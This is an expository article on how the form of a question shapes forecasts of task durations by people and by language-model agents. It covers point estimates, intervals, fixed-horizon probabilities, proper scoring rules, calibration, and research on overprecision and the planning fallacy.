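# How question format affects language models' forecasts of durations and deadlines

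## What each form of question asks for, and how answers are scored

A duration forecast is a judgment, made before a task ends, of how long the task will take. Builders, students and software teams make these forecasts, and so do language models now that many of them work as agents. An agent carries out a task over minutes or hours with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and its user wants to know when to come back.

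Questions about how long a task will take commonly call for one of three kinds of answer. A point estimate is a single number, such as "40 minutes". An interval is a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. A fixed-horizon probability is the probability that the task is done by a given time. In people, the choice of format affects how far off the answers are and how certain they look. People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take (the planning fallacy), and the ranges they give are mostly too narrow. Researchers have only begun to find out whether language models behave the same way, and their results are hard to compare without knowing what each question asks for and what counts as a good answer.

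### One task, three questions

Suppose a coding agent receives a bug report and its user asks how long the fix will take. The agent answers 60 minutes. When the user asks for a range that contains the true time with 90% probability, the agent gives 19 to 190 minutes. When the user asks how likely it is to finish within 30 minutes, it says 16%. All three answers could express the same belief about how long the fix will take, even though 60 minutes sounds precise and the tenfold range sounds almost useless.

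Let T be the unknown duration and F(t) the probability that T is at most t, meaning that the task is done by time t. F rises from 0 towards 1 as t grows. A quantile question gives a probability and asks for the corresponding time. The 95% quantile is the time at which F reaches 0.95, and the 50% quantile is the median. A fixed-horizon question does the reverse, giving a time and asking for the probability. The direction makes no difference mathematically, since both answers come from the same curve, but it may affect how well people answer. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment in which fixing the value and asking for the probability worked slightly but consistently better than the reverse.

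Interval questions also come in two forms. In interval production, the forecaster is given a probability, such as 90%, and supplies the bounds. In interval evaluation, the forecaster is given the bounds, such as 30 and 120 minutes, and supplies the probability, which is F(120) − F(30).

The agent's answers above come from one particular curve, a log-normal distribution with a median of 60 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.7. That means the natural logarithm of T follows an ordinary bell curve. Because e^0.7 is almost exactly 2, about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of two of the median. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution,

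F(t) = Φ( ln(t/60) / 0.7 ).

If a task's duration is lognormal with a median of 60 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.7, the task has a 16% chance of finishing within 30 minutes and an 84% chance of finishing within 120 minutes. The 5% and 95% quantiles are 60 · e^(±1.645 × 0.7), or 19 and 190 minutes. This shape is reasonable for tasks because durations can't be negative but can overrun by hours.

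A coherent forecaster's answers all lie on one curve. If the agent had given 30 to 120 minutes as its 90% interval and also a 16% chance of finishing within 30 minutes, the two answers would conflict. By convention, a 90% interval is central, meaning it leaves 5% on each side, so its lower end should be the 5% quantile. (Zero to 147 minutes also holds 90% of this distribution, but it isn't central.) Answers in one form can often be converted to another by assuming a shape for the curve, but *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) points out that a point estimate alone carries no information about uncertainty, so nobody can get a probability from it without outside data on past errors.

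### What a single number leaves open

The point estimate is the vaguest of the three requests, though it looks the simplest. "How long will it take?" could be a request for the mode (the single most likely duration), the median, or the mean (the average over many repetitions). On the example curve, the mode is at the peak, about 37 minutes, and the median is 60. The mean is about 77, because rare long overruns pull it up. The difference matters to a planner, since the agent has a 24% chance of finishing within 37 minutes and a 64% chance of finishing within 77.

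The prompts that researchers give to language models don't specify whether an estimate should be the mode, the median or the mean. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of 222 agent tasks, asked "How long will it take you to complete this task" and requested a number of minutes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) used a similar question and added "Give a specific estimate in seconds", which specifies the unit but not the statistic. When a model replied with a range anyway, Garikaparthi took the midpoint. This hardly matters for "1–2 minutes", but the midpoint of 19 to 190 minutes is about 104, well above the mode, the median and the mean.

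Human estimators also often leave unclear what their estimates mean. *Software Effort Estimation Terminology* (Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold) reviewed software engineering textbooks and papers and found that authors often use "effort estimate" without saying whether they mean the most likely, planned or budgeted effort. *Communication of Software Cost Estimates* (Jørgensen, 2014) drew on studies of 42 software companies and 423 developers, who meant many different things by an estimate and frequently did not say which. So if a developer says 37 minutes and the job takes an hour, it is hard to know whether the developer was optimistic or was answering a different question.

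The ambiguity gets worse at the scoring stage, because each measure of error has its own best answer. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, works these out in general, and for the example curve they come to the following:

- Squared error is lowest on average for the mean, 77 minutes.
- Absolute error is lowest for the median, 60.
- Absolute percentage error, the miss divided by the true duration, is lowest for about 37. (In general this optimum is a kind of reweighted median. For a log-normal it happens to coincide with the mode.)
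- Relative error, the miss divided by the forecast, is lowest for about 98.

Gneiting's simulation shows that an uninformed forecaster can outscore an informed one under some error measures. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and forecast the true mean each day, an optimist who always said 5, and a pessimist who always said 0.05. The pessimist narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and beat her by a wide margin on absolute percentage error. The optimist won on relative error. Gneiting recommends either naming the quantity wanted, such as the median, or disclosing the error measure before anyone forecasts. Either would add only a few words to a language model's prompt.

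### Ratios, and three ways to be wrong

A ten-minute error matters much more on a twelve-minute task than on one that takes all day, so researchers mostly compare durations as ratios, or equivalently as differences of logarithms. Forecasts of half and double the true time then count as equally large errors in opposite directions. Plain averages of ratios do not have this symmetry. If two tasks each take an hour and the forecasts are 30 and 120 minutes, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average of 1.25 suggests overestimation. Their geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 1, indicating no overall bias.

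Ofengenden and Andriushchenko build their main error measure this way. The deviation factor is the geometric mean, over all tasks, of whichever is larger, forecast/actual or actual/forecast:

deviation factor = exp( (1/N) · Σ |ln(forecastᵢ / actualᵢ)| ).

A score of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that forecasts are typically off by a factor of two in either direction. Because the score measures absolute error on the log scale, the best answer is the median. The score ignores how much time an error amounts to, so doubling a five-minute job counts the same as doubling a ten-hour job, although the extra ten hours would be far more disruptive.

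A perfect score is also impossible when the duration is truly uncertain. A forecaster who knows the example curve exactly and always answers 60 minutes still gets a deviation factor of 1.75, because the task itself varies. Forecasters can add different kinds of error to that minimum. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too long or too short. Overprecision is more certainty about the value than the errors justify, which makes intervals too narrow. Random error is scatter from one forecast to the next with no consistent direction. The table gives one case of each, for a large batch of tasks that all follow the example curve. The biased forecaster doubles every duration. The overprecise one has the right median but assumes a log standard deviation of 0.3. The noisy one centres the curve on 30 minutes for a random half of the tasks and on 120 minutes for the rest.

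| Forecaster | Median given | 90% interval given | Probability given for 30 min | Probability given for 120 min | Deviation factor | Outcomes inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60 | 19–190 | 16% | 84% | 1.75 | 90% |
| Biased | 120 | 38–379 | 2% | 50% | 2.25 | 74% |
| Overprecise | 60 | 37–98 | 1% | 99% | 1.75 | 52% |
| Noisy | 30 or 120 | 9–95 or 38–379 | 50% or 2% | 98% or 50% | 2.25 | 74% |

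Point estimates cannot reveal overprecision, so the overprecise forecaster scores as well on the deviation factor as the accurate one. The deviation factor also does not separate bias from noise. Separating them requires the geometric mean of forecast divided by actual, which is 2 for the biased forecaster and 1 for the noisy one.

AgentTime reports both typical error and average bias. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its natural runtime, the clock time it takes when nobody sets a duration or limit, were typically off by a factor of 3.8, compared with 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On average, Sol's forecasts were about 3 times too long, and Fable's were 1.3 times too long. If the log errors are roughly normal, the scatter around those averages is almost the same for both models (a log standard deviation of about 1.2), so nearly all of the difference in typical error comes from bias. This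 calculation is rough, but the distinction matters in practice because a user can correct a consistent threefold overestimate by dividing by three.

Answers at a single fixed horizon can also be misleading. At 30 minutes, the biased forecaster gives 2% and the overprecise one gives 1%, which are too close to distinguish them. Telling them apart requires a second horizon on the other side of the median, such as 120 minutes, where the biased forecaster gives 50% and the overprecise one gives 99%.

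The last column is the coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. With l and u for the bounds, and 1{…} equal to 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise,

coverage = (1/N) · Σ 1{lᵢ ≤ Tᵢ ≤ uᵢ}.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, a test of language models' numerical forecasts, interpret coverage below the target as overconfidence, with intervals that are too narrow. That is often right, but the biased forecaster's coverage falls to 74% even though its intervals are, as ratios, exactly as wide as they should be. The side on which the misses fall helps distinguish bias from overprecision. The biased forecaster's misses are nearly all tasks that finished before the lower bound, while the overprecise forecaster misses 24% of tasks on each side. The noisy forecaster also misses equally on both sides, and it is fair to call it overprecise,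 because a forecaster whose central estimate varies by a factor of two should widen its intervals to allow for that.

### Scores for ranges and probabilities

Coverage is a poor thing to optimise because a forecaster who always answers "between zero and infinity" gets 100% coverage. Adding a preference for narrow intervals does not fully fix this. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2004) simulated a series whose spread changes from step to step and tried several methods for making 95% intervals. One method reached that coverage with the smallest average width, 3.79 against 4.00 for intervals taken from the true distribution. Its intervals shrank to a single point when the next value was most uncertain.

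The scoring rule should be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. In the formulas below, lower scores are better.

For an interval the standard choice is the interval score, often called the Winkler score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For a central interval with probability 1 − α it is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (l − T) · 1{T < l} + (2/α) · (T − u) · 1{T > u}.

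The first term is the width and the other two are penalties for missing. At 90%, α is 0.1, so each minute by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 points. If the bug fix takes 150 minutes, the accurate forecaster's interval of 19 to 190 scores 171, its width. The overprecise forecaster's interval of 37 to 98 scores 61 for its width plus 20 × 52 for the miss, a total of 1,101. If the fix had taken 70 minutes, the overprecise forecaster would have had the lower, better score, 61 to 171, so scores from a handful of tasks are weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

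Long tasks would dominate an average of these scores, so Qin and Andriushchenko apply the same formula to the logarithms of l, u and T. The rule stays proper because taking logarithms does not change which quantile is which. On that scale, the accurate forecaster averages 2.9, the biased one 4.5 and the overprecise one 5.0. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) recommend also reporting the width and the two penalties separately, which shows whether a poor score comes from forecasting too long or too short.

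A single quantile needs the quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. For a stated p-quantile q,

(1{T ≤ q} − p) · (q − T).

Suppose the forecast q for the 95% quantile is 98 minutes. If the task's actual duration T is 150 minutes, the loss is 0.95 × 52, about 49. If T is 50 minutes, the loss is 0.05 × 48, or 2.4. Each minute of guessing too low adds nineteen times as much loss as a minute of guessing too high. Raising q by one minute adds 0.05 to the loss if the task would have finished by q and reduces it by 0.95 if not, and these effects balance on average when the chance of finishing by q is 95%. The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the two bounds, multiplied by 2/α. Gneiting shows that applying any increasing function, such as the logarithm, to both q and T leaves the same quantile as the best answer.

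For a fixed-horizon probability p the usual rule is the Brier score,

(p − o)²,

where o is 1 if the task was done by the named time and 0 if it was not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. This score is much gentler on overprecision than the interval measures are. At the 30-minute horizon the accurate forecaster averages 0.135 and the overprecise one 0.158, and the figures at 120 minutes are the same, although coverage has collapsed from 90% to 52%. Two studies of one forecaster, one using intervals and the other using these horizons, could easily come to different verdicts on how serious the problem is.

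The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, needs the whole curve:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt.

For each time t, the quantity in the integral is the Brier score of the question "done by t?", so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores over all possible deadlines. It also equals the average of twice the quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1. Few forecasters give a complete curve, but the CRPS can be approximated from either Brier scores or quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe an integrated Brier score, which averages Brier scores over a series of horizons. Bracher and colleagues describe the weighted interval score, which combines a median with several intervals. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of American case and death counts, asked its contributors for eleven intervals for this purpose.

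The CRPS is measured in minutes, and for a point estimate it equals the absolute error, so point estimates and curves can be compared directly. If the bug fix takes 90 minutes, the point estimate of 60 scores 30 and the accurate curve scores about 18. If it takes 62 minutes, the point estimate scores 2 and the curve scores about 11, which is worse because the curve spreads probability over other durations.

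### Right about deadlines, wrong about quantiles

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. That definition sounds like one property. For durations it splits in two, depending on which form of answer one checks. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, give formal definitions of both. Under threshold calibration, one picks a time t and collects all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same probability of being done by t; if that probability was 25%, a quarter of those tasks should be done by t, and the same should hold for every probability and every t. Under quantile calibration, one picks a level such as 50% and collects all the occasions on which the forecaster named the same median; half of those tasks should be done by then, and likewise for every level. (When durations come in lumps, such as whole hours,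 the exact share gives way to a pair of inequalities: at most half should finish before the stated median and at least half by it.)

A forecaster can pass the threshold test and fail the quantile test, as one of their small examples shows. The example, recast here as tasks that take one, two or three hours, has three kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | Forecast: done by 1 h / 2 h | Actual: done by 1 h / 2 h |
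|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% / 75% | 50% / 90% |
| B | 20% | 25% / 75% | 10% / 30% |
| C | 20% | 25% / 50% | 40% / 50% |

Every fixed-horizon probability is calibrated. The 25% forecast for one hour applies to B and C, which are equally common, and 10% of B tasks and 40% of C tasks are done by then, which averages to 25%. The 75% forecast for two hours applies to A and B. A is three times as common as B, and 90% of A tasks and 30% of B tasks are done by then, so the weighted average is 75%. The two 50% forecasts each match the actual rate. But the median, the earliest time with at least a 50% forecast, is two hours for both B and C, and only 40% of those tasks are done by two hours. The errors cancel when forecasts are grouped by probability, but not when they are grouped by median time.

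Resin and colleagues also construct the opposite case, in which the quantiles pass and the deadline probabilities fail. This mismatch is easier to see with only a few quantiles, which is all that studies usually collect. For example, an agent may correctly give 19, 60 and 190 minutes as its 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, yet give a 35% probability of finishing within 30 minutes when the true probability is 16%. Any probability between 5% and 50% would be consistent with those quantiles.

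Coverage is an even weaker guarantee. Perez-Diaz and colleagues make this point about conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past errors to widen a forecast until its intervals reach their target coverage, but that guarantee nothing about the probability of any particular event. If 90% intervals contain 90% of outcomes and every miss is an overrun, the agent finishes by the upper bound 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%. A user who plans around that bound is therefore late twice as often as expected.

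## Why people's ranges are too narrow

When experimenters ask people for 90% intervals on unfamiliar quantities, the intervals typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time. The overprecise forecaster we invented for the bug-fix example is within that range, with 90% intervals that contained 52% of outcomes.

Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, examined how well untrained people could put probabilities on quantities they did not know. Their subjects estimated ten of these, Block and Harper write, including the total egg production of the United States. Far too many of the true values fell outside the stated ranges. Alpert and Raiffa's advice to their subjects, which Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) quote in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, was "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (A fractile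 is a quantile.)

Psychologists call this overconfidence, but they also use the word for other things. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three meanings, using a ten-question quiz as an example. A student who thinks she got five answers right when she got three has overestimated herself. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. The third meaning, overprecision, is being too sure of an estimate, whether it is too high or too low. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure they scored below five, and twenty scored above five, the group is overprecise even though those twenty did better than they thought.

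A developer who expects a task to take 40 minutes and needs 60 has overestimated her speed, which is a bias. Moore and Healy find that overestimation reverses on easy tasks, where people tend to underrate their performance. Overprecision, which is giving ranges that are too narrow, hardly ever reverses. In the studies they reviewed, changing the form of the question changed how overprecise people were but did not make them underprecise.

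They also point out that about three quarters of the studies of overestimation asked people how confident they were that a particular answer was right. Answers to that question can't separate overestimation from overprecision. A single fixed-horizon question has the same weakness, which is why the biased and overprecise forecasters looked alike at 30 minutes.

### Changing only the question

Narrow ranges do not simply express narrow beliefs, because people's overconfidence depends heavily on how the question is asked. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) found that people were extremely overconfident when they gave ranges but fairly realistic when they gave probabilities for one side of the scale, such as the probability that Burma has more than a certain number of inhabitants. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003)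 report that even when people give ranges they are supposedly 100% certain of, often only about 40% of the true values fall inside.

Asking about one side of the scale differs from asking for a range in more than one way, however, so Hansson and colleagues ran a tighter comparison. Twenty students produced ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, with forty ranges at each of three levels of certainty (50%, 75% and 100%). Another twenty students gave the probability that each of those same ranges contained the true population, so only the direction of the question differed. The students who evaluated ranges were overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average, significantly less than those who had produced them. When the evaluators then produced ranges themselves, they were as overconfident as the first group.

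In two further experiments, reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that evaluating the same intervals almost eliminated the overconfidence. They also turned the finding into a procedure. For the bug fix, the first question to a developer might be how likely the task is to take between 37 and 98 minutes. If she says 70% and the target is 90%, the next question uses a wider range, and so on until she says 90%. The final range is less overprecise than one she would have named directly. But when people went back to naming ranges, they made them too narrow again.

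Smaller changes to the question have had less consistent effects. Soll and Klayman (2004) split the request for an 80% range into two questions, one asking for a number people were 90% sure was below the truth and the other for a number they were 90% sure was above it. People's ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when they gave the range all at once and 57% when they gave the two bounds separately, which is still well short of 80%.

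It makes even less difference whether a question fixes a probability and asks for a value or fixes a value and asks for a probability. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found only a slight advantage for fixed values, though they were also a little faster to use and most participants preferred them. Across the wider literature, neither format reliably gives better calibration. So the large effect in the Burma studies probably has a more specific cause than which quantity the question fixes.

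### Spreading probability over the whole scale

In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) tried a more thorough change called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). It divides the whole scale into bins, and the forecaster gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. For a duration, the bins might be under 15 minutes, 15 to 30, 30 to 60 and so on. Adding up the probabilities from the shortest bin gives a fixed-horizon probability at every boundary. The experimenters then compute a 90% range by starting at the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%.

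| Quantity | Participants | Truth inside a directly stated 90% range | Truth inside a 90% range computed from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh, one month ahead | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| High temperature in Washington, one month ahead | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The bins did not make people better at locating the answer. The midpoints of the ranges were about equally far from the truth in both formats, and the improvement in the presidents experiment came with ranges that averaged 36 years instead of 18. The Pittsburgh participants also gave separate 5% and 95% quantiles, which did no better than a range given all at once (74% for both). This is hard to reconcile with Soll and Klayman's result.

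The temperature experiments are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest. All the Pittsburgh forecasts were for days whose highs turned out to be between 67 and 73°F, so 103 people were in effect answering one question. If that month had been unusually cold, the ranges of many well-calibrated forecasters would have missed at once. The presidents experiment has less of this problem because its sixteen different answers are spread over a century.

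Some of the width may also come from the bins themselves. Someone who is certain that it will be 33°F still has to put her probability in a bin, and some of the Washington participants had bins 20 degrees wide. Haran and colleagues found that people with twenty bins gave some probability to more of them than people with ten (6.4 against 4.2), but not enough to make up for the narrower bins. When the bins were all 10 degrees wide, the computed ranges averaged 33 degrees on both the original scale and one twice as long.

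Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that some people put probability in bins they considered impossible because the task seemed to call for it. That would widen the computed range without making anyone less sure. They therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first predicted an outcome, such as how many points an American football team would score. Some then filled in a set of bins, and afterward everyone rated how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the actual score. In one study, participants also chose between a certain 20 cents and a bet on their prediction that could win them 40 cents.

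Hu and Simmons expected that filling in the bins would reduce people's confidence. Across ten preregistered studies, it usually raised confidence and sometimes had no effect. They think that dividing probability among the outcomes reinforces what people already believe, because people put most of it near their original guess.

Haran and colleagues had reported earlier that people who used the bins first later gave wider ranges in the ordinary format, about 21 years compared with 16, which suggested that they had learned to consider more possibilities. Hu and Simmons ran what they describe as a cleaner test of that carryover and could not reproduce it. The bins still produce ranges that contain the truth more often, which may be all a planner needs, but there is little sign that using them makes people less certain.

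A simpler correction would be to multiply every range by a constant, but the right constant is hard to choose. Ranges are sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be, which calls for a factor of 2.5, but the shortfall varies a lot between subjects and between ways of asking. In a reply printed in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently, though he thinks some psychological ones might help a lot. He says he does not know the literature well.

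### A few cases from memory

Hansson and colleagues explain the Burma results with the naive sampling model, which doesn't assume that people want to look knowledgeable. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) gives the main statement of the model. In this model, a person judging Burma's population recalls a few other Asian countries and treats them as representative of all Asian countries. The person remembers those few accurately but ignores how much such a small sample can leave out.

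Suppose a developer is forecasting how long the bug fix will take. The true distribution is the example curve, with a median of 60 minutes. She remembers four similar fixes, which took 35, 50, 70 and 110 minutes.

- Asked for a range that is certain to contain the answer, she gives the shortest and the longest, 35 to 110 minutes. On the true curve that range holds 59% of outcomes.
- Asked for a 50% range, she gives the middle of her sample. With Hansson and colleagues' rule for interpolating between cases, that is about 46 to 80 minutes, which holds 30% of outcomes.
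- Asked how likely she is to finish within an hour, she counts two cases out of four and says 50%, which is correct.

This sample is not an unlucky one. Suppose the new task and the four remembered tasks all come from the same distribution, and rank the five by duration. The new task is equally likely to take any of the five places, and it falls outside the remembered range whenever it is the shortest or the longest, which happens 40% of the time. In general, the range from the smallest to the largest of n remembered cases contains the next one with probability

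(n − 1) / (n + 1).

With three cases, this is 50%, and Hansson and colleagues found the same figure when they simulated the process with real country populations. Reaching 90% takes nineteen cases.

A small sample tends to be less spread out than the population it comes from, and its centre tends to differ from the population's. Hansson and colleagues calculate how these two errors affect a 50% range based on four cases from a normal distribution. Coverage falls to 39% when they allow only for the reduced spread, and to 34% when they also allow for the error in the centre.

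Proportions do not have this problem on average. Each remembered fix has a 16% chance of having taken under 30 minutes, so the remembered share also averages 16% over many samples. This is also why evaluating a range works better than producing one. If a colleague judges the developer's range of 35 to 110 minutes using four fixes she remembers herself, on average 59% of them will fall inside it, which is the correct share. If the developer judges the range using the four cases she used to produce it, all of them fall inside and she answers 100%. The advantage therefore depends on recalling new cases. Hansson and colleagues' evaluators were still 10 points overconfident when the model predicted almost no overconfidence, and they suggest this is because different students probably thought of many of the same countries.

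Answers can be right on average without being calibrated, though. If the true probability that a fix takes under 30 minutes is 16% and each developer remembers four fixes, about half of them would remember none that short and would say 0%. The others would say 25% or more. Their answers would average out correctly, but hardly any individual answer could be trusted. Hansson and colleagues score evaluation by subtracting the share of ranges that contained the truth from the average stated probability, so these errors cancel out. The naive sampling model therefore gives a reason to prefer probability questions for removing a consistent error, but it does not show that one person's answer is reliable.

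Later work supports the idea that people consult only a few cases. In four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), participants sometimes guessed values even though they showed, when questioned, that they knew these were the least probable. That is expected if people recall a few cases as they answer and happen to get unusual ones, but odd if they consult the whole distribution. So a small sample can distort a point estimate as well as a range.

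The evidence on experts is mixed. If overprecision comes from having few cases to recall, experience should reduce it, and Hansson and colleagues cite evidence that experts are often better calibrated. But Haran and colleagues list several studies in which experts, like novices, gave ranges that were too narrow. Either experts recall no more cases than other people when they answer, despite knowing more, or something else is narrowing their ranges.

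One older explanation is anchoring. A person starts from a best guess, say 60 minutes, moves outwards to find a bound, and stops at the first value that seems far enough away, even though many values beyond it are also possible. Anchoring would explain why asking for each bound separately sometimes helps, since each question gives the person a reason to think again. It less easily explains why students who evaluated other people's ranges then produced narrow ones of their own, unless they went back to their own best guesses as soon as the format allowed it. Hu and Simmons also got the same result whether people made their best guess before or after filling in the bins, but this is only indirect evidence against anchoring because they measured confidence rather than the width of ranges.

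### Useful answers and safe answers

Another explanation is that people answer as they would in conversation, where a range has to be narrow enough to be informative. Saying that the population of the United Kingdom is between 1 million and 1 billion is certainly correct but tells the listener almost nothing, so people usually give a narrower range, such as 60 to 80 million, and risk being wrong. Listeners judge an error partly by how precise the answer was meant to be. When an experimenter asks for a 90% range, people may therefore give one that would be useful in ordinary conversation and pay little attention to the 90%.

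This would explain why probability questions produce less overprecision. A narrow range rules out more possible answers than a wide one, so people always feel some pressure to narrow their ranges. Answers of "95%" and "50%" each rule out every other percentage, so people can't make an answer more informative by raising the probability.

It would also explain why people sometimes give much the same range whatever level of certainty they are asked for. In one experiment, ranges meant to be 99% certain were not measurably wider than ranges meant to be 75% certain. On the bug-fix curve, the 75% range is 27 to 134 minutes and the 99% range is 10 to 364 minutes, so a forecaster who was actually reading off quantiles would be unlikely to give similar ranges for both. The students in Hansson and colleagues' study did widen their ranges as the required certainty rose, perhaps because each student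 answered at all three levels and could see that the ranges were supposed to differ.

In the most direct test, experimenters asked people for ten 90% ranges and then asked how many of the ten contained the truth. The average answer was six, whereas someone with 90% confidence in each range would have said nine. If the true number is four, which is within the usual range of results, it falls five short of nine. Three of those five are explained by people giving ranges in which they had less than 90% confidence, and the other two by overconfidence.

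In experiments, combining frequency questions of this kind with payment for accuracy reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. A 50-point gap between stated certainty and actual hits would shrink to about 18 points. The researchers concluded that much of the effect comes from the response format, and that people strongly dislike giving wide ranges.

That is good evidence that much of the problem lies in the answers people give rather than in what they believe, but it does not settle which account is right. A person estimating how many of her ranges are correct may recall new cases as she does so, and then the naive sampling model also predicts a number below nine. Payment separates the two accounts better, because it gives people a reason to stop trying to be informative but should help someone relying on four remembered cases only if it prompts her to remember more. The 65% is for frequency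 questions and payment together, so the effect of payment alone is unclear.

Defenders of narrow ranges argue that they are not a mistake. A friend who asks when you will arrive for dinner wants to hear "about half past five" and would be annoyed by "between five and eight", even if only the second answer is a true 90% range. This argument has some merit, and the instructions in some experiments encourage narrow ranges. Hansson and colleagues asked for the "(smallest)" interval of which people were 75% certain, and a student trying to follow the instructions might well have paid more attention to "smallest" than to "75%".

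But if overprecision persisted under clear instructions and the right payment, politeness could not explain it. Paying people for every range that contains the truth rewards infinitely wide ranges, and people paid for getting exactly nine out of ten right can give nine infinitely wide ranges and one that is obviously wrong. Paying by the interval score, which is a proper scoring rule, avoids both problems. The 100% ranges are already hard to explain by politeness, since no ordinary meaning of "certain" allows for being wrong more than half the time.

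The habit of giving useful answers may well be too ingrained for people to drop it for a small payment in a laboratory. That would explain why their ranges are narrow, but relying on those ranges for planning would be just as risky.

The width of people's ranges is a poor measure of how sure they are. In one of Hu and Simmons's studies, people's ratings of their own confidence predicted whether they would bet on their forecasts (a correlation of 0.28), but the width of their 90% ranges was almost unrelated to whether they would bet (−0.05). Li (2024) found that different measures of precision agree less than they should. Whether an effect appears can also depend on the measure. In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore found that older people were more certain of their judgments when they answered with probabilities, but not when they gave quantiles or intervals.

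### Knowing that one does not know

Soll and colleagues studied quantities that vary from case to case, as task times do, such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. The answer is uncertain both because commutes differ from person to person and because the forecaster does not know exactly how they differ or what a typical one is. A good range has to be wider than the real spread of commutes to allow for this lack of knowledge.

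In three experiments, people's distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, which is somewhat better than a sample of four would give them. They were still overconfident because they allowed too little for the chance that their whole distribution was too high or too low. They were aware of how little they knew, but did not know how to widen their forecasts to reflect this.

So telling people to admit what they don't know, as Alpert and Raiffa did, isn't enough, because they may admit it and still not know how far to move the bounds. The noisy forecaster in the bug-fix example has the same problem. To raise its coverage from 74% to 90%, it would have to set its bounds by dividing and multiplying the median by about 4.9 instead of 3.2. For a median of 30 minutes, the range would widen from 9 to 95 minutes to 6 to 147 minutes.

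## How the question changes people's forecasts of durations and dates

Most of the evidence that people's ranges are too narrow comes from quantities such as populations and temperatures, which people's forecasts don't affect. Task durations differ in that they have a minimum but no maximum, people can state them in hours or days, and the forecaster often does the work herself, so she can help her forecast come true.

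### What is different about time

In *Time Predictions*, a book on how people judge working time, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) illustrate how long even a small task can take with the poet Franz Wright, who spent six years on a five-line poem. They have yet to see a set of task times with a long tail on the short side. One reason is that delays lead to more delays. Work on the Sagrada Familia cathedral in Barcelona began in 1883 and took so long that it ran into a civil war and two world wars. A project that goes quickly has less time for further good luck.

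A project can overrun even when the forecasts for its tasks are too high as often as they are too low, because of the long tail. In one software project with 443 recorded tasks, the forecasts were too high for 215 and too low for 196, but the total came to 3,130 hours against a forecast of 2,723. A task forecast at 30 hours adds 270 hours if it takes ten times as long, but saves only 27 if it takes a tenth of the time. For ten bug fixes that follow the example curve, the medians add up to 10 hours but the expected total is about 12.8. So a forecaster who gives the correct median for every task and adds them up will still, on average, forecast too low a total.

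A forecast of working time can change the work itself. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a company that paid project leaders a bonus for accurate forecasts. The next year, accuracy improved greatly but productivity fell. The leaders had forecast times that they were almost certain to meet, then spent the spare hours on extra testing, training and documentation. Forecasts that are too low can also affect the work. In one experiment, programmers made more errors when the experimenters set the forecast 40% below what their earlier work suggested. So even under a proper scoring rule, forecasters may score well only because they made the work fit the forecast.

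### When students expect to finish

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in 1979 for the belief that one's own project will go as planned even though most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested it by telephoning 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asking each for three dates.

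| Question | Average forecast | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| If everything goes as well as it possibly could | 27 days | 11% |
| As accurately as possible | 34 days | 30% |
| If everything goes as poorly as it possibly could | 49 days | 49% |

The students who finished before the records ended took 55 days on average. Their best estimates were much closer to their own best case than to their worst case, and even the worst case was slightly too short on average, though that difference could be chance. Asking for the worst case removed most of the bias, but the typical miss was still about 23 days because some forecasts were now too long. Even so, students who expected to take longer generally did (a correlation of 0.77).

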